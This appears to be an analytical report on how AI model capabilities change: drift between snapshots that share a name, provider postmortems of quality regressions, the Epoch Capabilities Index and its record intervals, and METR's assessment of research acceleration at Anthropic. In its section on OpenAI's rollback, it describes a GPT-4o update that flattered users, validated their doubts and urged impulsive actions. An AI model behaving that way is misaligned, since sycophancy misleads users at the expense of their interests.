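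People who see the lack of such learning as a main limit on AI often compare models with employees. A bookkeeper is more useful after six months than on the first day, largely because of learning things that nobody wrote down. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue more broadly in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent needs to keep updating its approximations from its own experience. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but the mixed results with self-distillation suggest that a cure is not yet routine. He and Javed also have a stake in this, because they founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously.

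Others argue that long contexts, memory and frequent retraining can provide most of the benefit of updating weights from live use. The best evidence for this comes from tests of learning new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues tested their model on natural disasters that happened after its training. When the software always supplied the right article, the model got 91% of answers fully correct, against 89% when self-distillation had put the facts into its weights. Real retrieval sometimes finds the wrong article, so 91% is close to a best case for retrieval, but updating the weights did not beat it.

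Long tasks do not always require new weights either. Composer can read only 200,000 tokens at once, but Cursor trained it to summarise its work and continue from the summary, so it can work through millions of tokens. Retraining covers improvements that many users need, and OpenAI now replaces its best model about every two months.

The case is weaker for skills that are hard to put into words. Cassano says some of Cursor's tools behave in ways that are hard to describe in a prompt, but training can teach the model to use them well. Existing memory systems also gain fairly little from experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested leading AI systems on sequences of tasks in six fields, where earlier tasks could help with later ones. The best system achieved a normalized gain of only 25.4% over the same system starting fresh each time. On most tasks, keeping the earlier work in the model's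 context worked better than using purpose-built memory software.

That result shows that learning from experience is still a weakness. It doesn't show that changing the weights would fix it, because the benchmark has not yet tested methods that change them. For now, memory seems to be enough for facts and preferences that fit in a few sentences, and the dispute is mainly about skills that are hard to put into words. Frequent releases do little for skills specific to one workplace, since the developer has no reason to train everyone's model on them. Cursor is exploring a middle course, tailoring Composer to particular organizations by training it on their own use.

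## Whether a named model improves between releases

Few products learn from live use, but many models change while keeping the same name. For example, OpenAI released new snapshots of GPT-4o in August and November 2024. If models improved steadily between named releases, later snapshots should score higher than earlier ones.

### Scores of snapshots that share a name

Epoch AI lists ECI scores for many dated snapshots, using data from September 1, 2026. Nearly every score has a 90% interval, which shows how far off it might be.

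| Model | Earlier snapshot | Later snapshot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023: 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | June 2023: 121.9 (116.0–124.2) | −4.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024: 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | August 2024: 129.1 (124.1–130.7) | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024: 129.1 (124.1–130.7) | November 2024: 129.4 (125.0–131.2) | +0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024: 122.5 (116.7–124.4) | September 2024: 130.4 (124.5–132.0) | +7.9 |
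| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024: 130.0 (fixed) | October 2024: 134.3 (129.9–138.7) | +4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024: 133.1 (128.6–135.6) | March 2025: 137.1 (134.0–138.7) | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025: 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | May 2025: 143.0 (139.6–145.8) | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025: 143.0 (139.6–145.8) | June 2025: 145.8 (144.1–147.6) | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026: 149.2 (147.5–151.2) | August 2026: 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | +5.9 |

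Only two of these rows have intervals that don't overlap. The gap is just a tenth of a point for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but much larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's April version scored about the same as GPT-5.4 Mini, and its August version about the same as Claude Opus 4.6. We can't tell from the scores what DeepSeek changed, but a model can clearly become much more capable through an update that keeps the same name.

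Requiring the two scores' intervals not to overlap is a strict test. When a score rises, let a be the distance from the earlier score to the top of its interval, and b the distance from the later score to the bottom of its interval. The intervals don't overlap only if the rise is larger than a + b. But two independent errors are unlikely to both be large and both exaggerate the rise, so a rise larger than √(a² + b²) is already hard to explain by uncertainty alone.

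By this looser test, DeepSeek-V3 is borderline, since its rise and its threshold are both about 4.0 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose 5.5 points between May and September 2024, from 127.2 to 132.7, which exceeds its threshold of 4.7. GPT-4 fell 4.3 points, less than its threshold of 5.9, and the changes in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also within the uncertainty.

Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, so all the uncertainty about the model's gain appears in the October version's score. The gain could be between −0.15 and 8.7 points. The model probably improved, but the data don't quite rule out no change.

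The looser test assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, which may not be true of two snapshots tested on many of the same benchmarks. A better method would calculate an interval for the change between the snapshots. Epoch AI already recalculates the index 500 times from resampled data to estimate its trend lines, and the differences between the two snapshots across those recalculations would give this interval, but the published table has only one interval per model.

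In the full table, the later snapshot scored higher in 15 of the 19 comparisons between consecutive snapshots with the same name. If rises and falls were equally likely, 15 or more rises would happen only about 1% of the time. So new snapshots do tend to be better, as one would expect when developers choose which ones to release. But the median change is only 1.6 points. GPT-4o gained 0.6 points in six months, during which OpenAI released o1-preview, under a new name, with a score of 135.8.

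The index also misses many updates. It lists GPT-5.5 Instant once, although OpenAI has since updated the model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. Benchmarks of maths, coding and knowledge would show little of these changes.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known comparison of snapshots is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same 500 questions about whether a number is prime, 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, 50 easy programming problems, and 467 visual puzzles.

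| Measure | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on prime numbers | 97.6% to 2.4% | 7.4% to 86.8% |
| Direct answers to sensitive questions | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Code that passed exactly as written | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| Visual puzzles solved | About 2 points higher | About 2 points higher |

Many people took the GPT-4 column as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse. Users had suspected this for months, and there was a popular rumour that OpenAI was doing it to save computing costs, which OpenAI denied. Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting this.

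The results on code look much less alarming once formatting is considered. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks before and after its programs, and the testing website rejected anything that was not pure code. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the March and June programs are otherwise almost the same. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that the test did not check whether the code was correct. GPT-4 also gave fewer direct answers to sensitive questions, which may have been an improvement. It became harder to trick with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions. It directly answered 78% of questions asked this way in March and 31% in June.

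When Narayanan and Kapoor added composite numbers to the prime-number test, they found that both versions of GPT-4 were mostly guessing and only the usual guess had changed. They made the composites by multiplying two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30, so that a model could not get the answer from the last digit. All four snapshots did about equally badly. Chen and colleagues also tested both primes and composites in a revised version of their paper, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results may differ because ordinary composites include many even numbers and multiples of five, which are easy to recognise.

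The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning when told to think step by step. Its average answer on the prime-number questions shrank from 821 characters to about 4. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change but did not think it mattered much, because the models rarely carried out the steps even when they wrote them down. In a later summary, they wrote that getting the same capability out of the model now took slightly different prompts (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023).

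The evidence supports their main conclusion, that GPT-4's behaviour changed a great deal and that the paper did not show a general loss of capability. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. Even without a loss of capability, a change in behaviour can break software that relies on the model. For example, a program that expects plain code fails if the model adds formatting marks.

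### Updates that made products worse

Providers have since published detailed accounts of several cases in which their own changes lowered a model's quality while its name stayed the same.

| Product or model | What went wrong | Period | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | New weights made the model sycophantic | April 24–29, 2025 | Full rollout; no count of users |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 16, 2025 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
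| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | A server setting corrupted some output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | No figure |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | A bug dropped likely tokens | Late August to September 12, 2025 | No figure |
| Claude Code | Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | No figure |
| Claude Code | A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
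| Claude Code | New instructions limited answer length | April 16–20, 2026 | No figure |

#### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

Sycophancy is a tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated GPT-4o flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the problem, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

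OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. That is an upper limit on the number affected, since not all of them would have used GPT-4o in those few days.

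Whether this update was an improvement depended on what OpenAI measured. It did well on maths, coding and early user approval, but it made the product so much worse in other ways that OpenAI withdrew the update.

#### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

A model can also get worse without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the software and servers that run Claude. The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Few requests were affected until August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misrouted many more. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

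About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud platform, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's the figure was below 0.0004%.

The second fault gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors.

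The third bug was harder to find. To choose the next token, the software identifies the most likely candidates. Two parts of this calculation used different numerical precision and could produce different results for which token was most likely, so that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

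Anthropic's usual tests caught none of this at first, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A wrong word in the middle of a coding task may add steps without changing the final result, so a benchmark that scores only the result will miss it. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults occurred.

#### Claude Code in 2026

The following spring, users complained about Claude Code for weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three more changes, which also affected two related products. None of the changes involved the model's weights or the API, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also notes.

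The first change was deliberate. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. In internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks at medium effort. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on the default, and Anthropic restored the high default after 34 days.

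The second change was meant to make it cheaper and quicker to resume an old session. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive. Code review and several kinds of automated test missed the bug, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. When Anthropic later asked its models to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

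The third change added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one test showed that the word limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models and, in the 2025 account, that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Both statements can be true of the model even when users get a worse product. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic knowingly gave up a little quality for speed. Earlier that year, OpenAI accidentally cut GPT-5.2's Extended thinking time, which had a similar effect.

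### How to separate drift from chance

In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. That is a good reason to take complaints seriously, but complaints are hard to interpret. People may also think a model has declined because they notice more of its limitations the longer they use it.

Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports a poll by the technology site Android Authority. More than 1,200 people voted, and over 60% said Gemini had got worse in recent months. The voters chose to take part after the site had covered complaints about Gemini, so the figure probably overstates how common this view is. The poll also can't show whether the perceived decline came from new weights, a serving fault, a changed setting or higher expectations.

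The obvious alternative is to put the same questions to the same endpoint, meaning the address through which software reaches a model, on different dates. The difficulty is that scores vary by chance. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, and the tester draws a new set of n similar questions on the second date, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is:

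√(2p(1 − p)/n)

If a model scores about 80% on 500 questions on each of two dates, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points. A change of up to 5 points could therefore easily be chance, and a real drop of 3 points would not stand out. For a 3-point drop to reach the usual 95% threshold, the tester would need about 1,400 questions on each date.

Faults that affect few requests are much harder to detect. Even if all of the 0.8% of requests initially sent to the wrong servers had failed completely, a model with 80% accuracy would have lost only 0.64 points, and detecting that would take about 30,000 questions on each date. In the worst hour the loss could have been up to 13 points, which a 500-question test would detect only if someone ran it during that hour. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

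Asking the same questions on both dates makes the test more sensitive, because the tester can look only at questions whose result changed. Suppose that out of 500 questions, 30 go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right. The score has fallen by 4 points, which could be chance if each date had used a different set of questions. But if nothing had changed, the 40 switches should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen about once in 500 tries.

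It also helps to test the same version twice on the same day. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers will differ even when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each gave the same answer in March and June on about 90% of the visual puzzles. Estimating how many of the other 10% were due to the update requires knowing how often one version gives different answers to the same puzzle.

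These calculations assume that each request is an independent sample of what users get. Anthropic's routing fault broke that assumption, because a test whose first request reached a good server would tend to keep reaching that server. A tester using a single account could have found nothing wrong even when the fault was at its worst. Using several accounts, starting fresh sessions and spreading the requests over the day would reduce that risk.

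A tester also has to test the product people use. Someone who monitored Claude through the API in March and April 2026 would have found no change, because all three problems were in products built on it. Claude Code users would have had to test Claude Code itself, with its default settings and after a break of more than an hour. Even then, they could have shown that the answers had got worse, but not why. Anthropic could remove one line of its system prompt and hold everything else constant, which nobody outside the company can do.

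## How often the best available model is replaced, and by how much

Updates that keep a model's name usually change its score only a little, so most progress at the frontier comes from new models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows when each new record was set and roughly how much it improved on the last one. The meaning of an ECI point depends on how Epoch AI calculates the index.

### How the index joins many benchmarks

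A single benchmark is useful for comparing models only for a while, because very weak models all score close to 0%, very strong ones all score close to 100%, and models now pass through the range in between quickly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains how the ECI addresses this by combining around 40 benchmarks of varying difficulty into one scale that covers a wider range of ability.

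The statistical method, item response theory, comes from education, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams. It gives each model one number for its capability, C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model's expected score on a benchmark forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against the model's capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score climbs around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

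| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

Epoch AI's software estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties together by looking for values that fit all the available scores. Suppose model A took only easy tests, model C took only hard ones, and several other models took both. The other models' results show how much harder the hard tests are, so the software can put A and C on the same scale even though they have no test in common.

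Benchmark scores alone don't determine the ECI's scale or zero point. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave all the expected benchmark scores unchanged, and so would adding 10 to every capability and difficulty. Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 sets both the scale and the zero point, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

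A model's score can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds results for other models, because the software fits all the results together. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can be excellent in its field and still get a low score, and that developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

### The November 2026 revision

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed the statistics behind the index. The old method found the best-fitting score for each model and estimated uncertainty by repeating the fit on resampled data. The new Bayesian method starts with a wide range of possible values for every capability and difficulty, then uses the benchmark results to calculate how probable each combination is. A model's ECI is now the average of its possible values, weighted by probability. Barry's reasons for the change, given in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian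 model*, include better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Checking whether two intervals overlap cannot produce these probabilities.

The new method's distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI treats a perfect score as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. Under the method's formula, on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it 22 points above. A model's results on harder benchmarks limit the effect, but the choice probably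 matters most for the strongest models, which get the most perfect scores.

### A new record about every 53 days

Epoch AI lists 13 records since the first reasoning models. These scores date from September 1, 2026, before the revision.

| Record holder | Released | ECI | Gain | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 136.6 | – | – |
| o1 | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
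| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 31, 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro | June 10, 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 |
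| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 |

The 12 gaps add up to 635 days, or about 53 days each. OpenAI set ten of the records, Google two and Anthropic one.

The median gain is 2.2 points. For a model that gets about half of a benchmark right, that would add about 11 percentage points on ARC-AGI and about 4 on WeirdML. Someone who switched to each new record holder might notice some of these gains and miss others.

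Most of the gains are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Only o1's 90% interval lies entirely above that of the previous record holder. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record by 0.8 points, but its interval is more than six points wide, so the probability that it is actually better is not much above 50%. But the total rise of 26 points is far too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI's own releases show a similar rhythm.

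| Model | Released | ECI | Pro version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 150.3 (October) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | 149.6 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 153.3 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 156.2 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 156.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 158.7 | 161.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 161.1 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | – |
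| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | – | – |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI released a new model every 56 days on average. The version numbers are a poor guide to how much each model improved. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 then gained almost four points in four weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the standard GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.5 Pro, so it did not set a new record.

### Why small steps look like a smooth line

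The frontier stays the same until a new model sets a record. Someone who always used the best model would have had o1 for 104 days without any improvement, then Gemini 2.5 Pro for 16 days, and then o3.

This is hard to see on a chart of the whole period because each step is on average a twelfth of the total rise, and Epoch AI fits its trend only to the record-setting models, which leaves out the flat stretches between them. Frequent releases make the same progress look smoother. If companies had released only GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 after o1-mini, the trend would have had nearly the same slope, but the chart would have shown two steps of about 13 points each.

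More frequent releases can make research progress look faster than it is. If a lab's research advances by a steady 12 points a year and the lab releases its latest model once a year, its public model is on average six months old and 6 points behind its research. If the lab switches to a release every two months, the average lag falls to one month, or 1 point. The new schedule gives the public a one-time gain of 5 points, and a trend fitted across the switch would make research appear to have sped up.

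Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this by drawing a straight line from each record to the next and taking a value for each day. In the imaginary lab's case, both schedules would then give the same line, rising 12 points a year. Using one value per day also prevents months with many releases from counting more than months with few. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with the records alone, with each record carried forward until the next, and with the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

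Frequent releases still have some effect after interpolation. All the scores contain some error, and a model is more likely to set a record if the error raises its score. More releases mean more chances for that to happen. The set of numbered models is less affected because it includes models that set no record.

### Whether progress has sped up

The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The division is rough because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

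A year at the faster rate would take a model from 140 to 154. By the formula above, its expected score would rise from about 25% to 86% on ARC-AGI, and from 39% to 67% on WeirdML. This progress is rapid but linear, with the index gaining about the same number of points each year rather than doubling. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's task length. If that still holds, 14 points a year would mean that task length doubles every 4.3 months.

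Progress might be accelerating continuously rather than following two straight lines, which would lead to very different forecasts. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight candidate curves, from a single straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date (the fastest). The others included separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one automatically chosen break, and several curves that bend upward.

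Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the next six months of results, then added the next data point and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a curve that fits past data closely but predicts badly. Epoch AI ran the test on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task length, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2.

Progress sped up on the ECI, METR's measure and the mathematics index. Across the three, two separate lines predicted best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. But several upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures, so it is unclear from these data whether progress has moved to a new steady rate or is still getting faster.

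WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under those conditions. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

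This exception weakens the claim that AI progress has sped up in general. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. For METR's measure, it found that the acceleration was 40% and came in October 2024.

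### Claude Fable 5.2

After Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no model set a record for the rest of the summer. GPT-6 Astra then reached 169. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 was tied with it for first, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The five-point gain over Astra was more than twice the median step.

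That score comes from the revised index, but it is roughly comparable with the older ones. Both versions use the same two fixed models, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the revision changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

The trend fitted to the records up to June predicted a score of about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range, and a one-point difference between the two methods could put it inside or outside the range. The June trend would not have reached 174 until about April 2027, so the model arrived about five months ahead of the trend.

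One model is not enough to establish a new trend, as Bogaart and colleagues also point out. More releases could soon show whether there is one. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months. Those simulations assumed a single, sudden change, and a gradual one would probably take longer to confirm.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

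METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published four days before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, provides more direct evidence of acceleration. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks on the study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

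The main public measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index (the ECI). According to a third-party profile of Epoch AI, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores cannot be compared with ECI scores. METR compared the AECI's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

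| Analysis | Recent rate compared with earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Estimate including all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two, not that its models became twice as capable. AP (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, which readers could easily misread as a finding about all kinds of work. METR considers the link between these benchmark scores and broader real-world capability uncertain.

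#### Rival explanations

The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, making the later climb look too steep. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The mix of tasks may matter too. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes differences between its strongest models harder to measure.

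Progress may also have jumped once instead of speeding up for good. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview, and asks whether this was temporary or the start of a faster trend.

Epoch AI's public scores show how much a step like that can affect the estimate. Anthropic's best model gained 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From there to Claude Opus 4.8, released on May 28, 2026, it gained 16.4 points a year, 1.3 times as fast. Ending the calculation at Claude Fable 5, released 12 days later, raises the ratio to 1.7, and ending it at Claude Fable 5.2 raises it to 1.9, close to METR's estimate. These figures are rough because each rate is calculated from a pair of models, but they show that most of the public evidence for a doubling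 comes from the Fable models.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. Including the unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

#### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without humans involved.

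Anthropic had been more cautious in public, writing in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

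#### The redactions

Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it did this to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

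Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR disclosed some reasons for caution. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work, and criticising redactions could affect METR's future access to companies. The published estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9. All are above 1, which supports some acceleration, but the range is too wide to plan around "twice as fast" as a firm figure.

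### Models the public cannot use

Public rankings leave out unreleased models. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies have internal models more powerful than their public ones and can run them with far more computing power than ordinary users have.

The speed of public progress therefore depends partly on release decisions. If a company always releases its models two months after finishing them, its public and internal models improve at the same rate. If the delay grows from two months to five over a year, the public gets nine months' worth of internal progress that year. If internal models improve by 14 points a year, the best public model would improve by 10.5. Shortening the delay again would temporarily speed up public progress, even if the pace of research stayed the same.

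Release decisions also determine who gets which model. Five of the 13 record holders were "pro" versions, which companies usually reserve for their more expensive plans. The quick models that answer everyday questions can be far behind. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6 when it came out in May 2026, about the same as the best model in early 2025.

GPT-5.6 Luna was still listed for free users in late November 2026. Its score of 156.2 would have matched the record in February. Even if free users had received as much reasoning time as the model used to get that score, they would have been about nine months and 18 points behind the best public model.

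## Compute, efficiency and price figures quoted as capability doublings

The best public models gain about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than doubling their scores at regular intervals. People often quote doubling times for other quantities in AI as if they described what AI can do. Most of these quantities involve compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model.

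| Quantity | Estimated rate | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | Grows 5 times a year | 5.2 months |
| Compute needed for a fixed test result | Falls to about a third each year | 8 months |
| Model size needed for a fixed test result | Falls to about a twelfth each year | 3.3 months |
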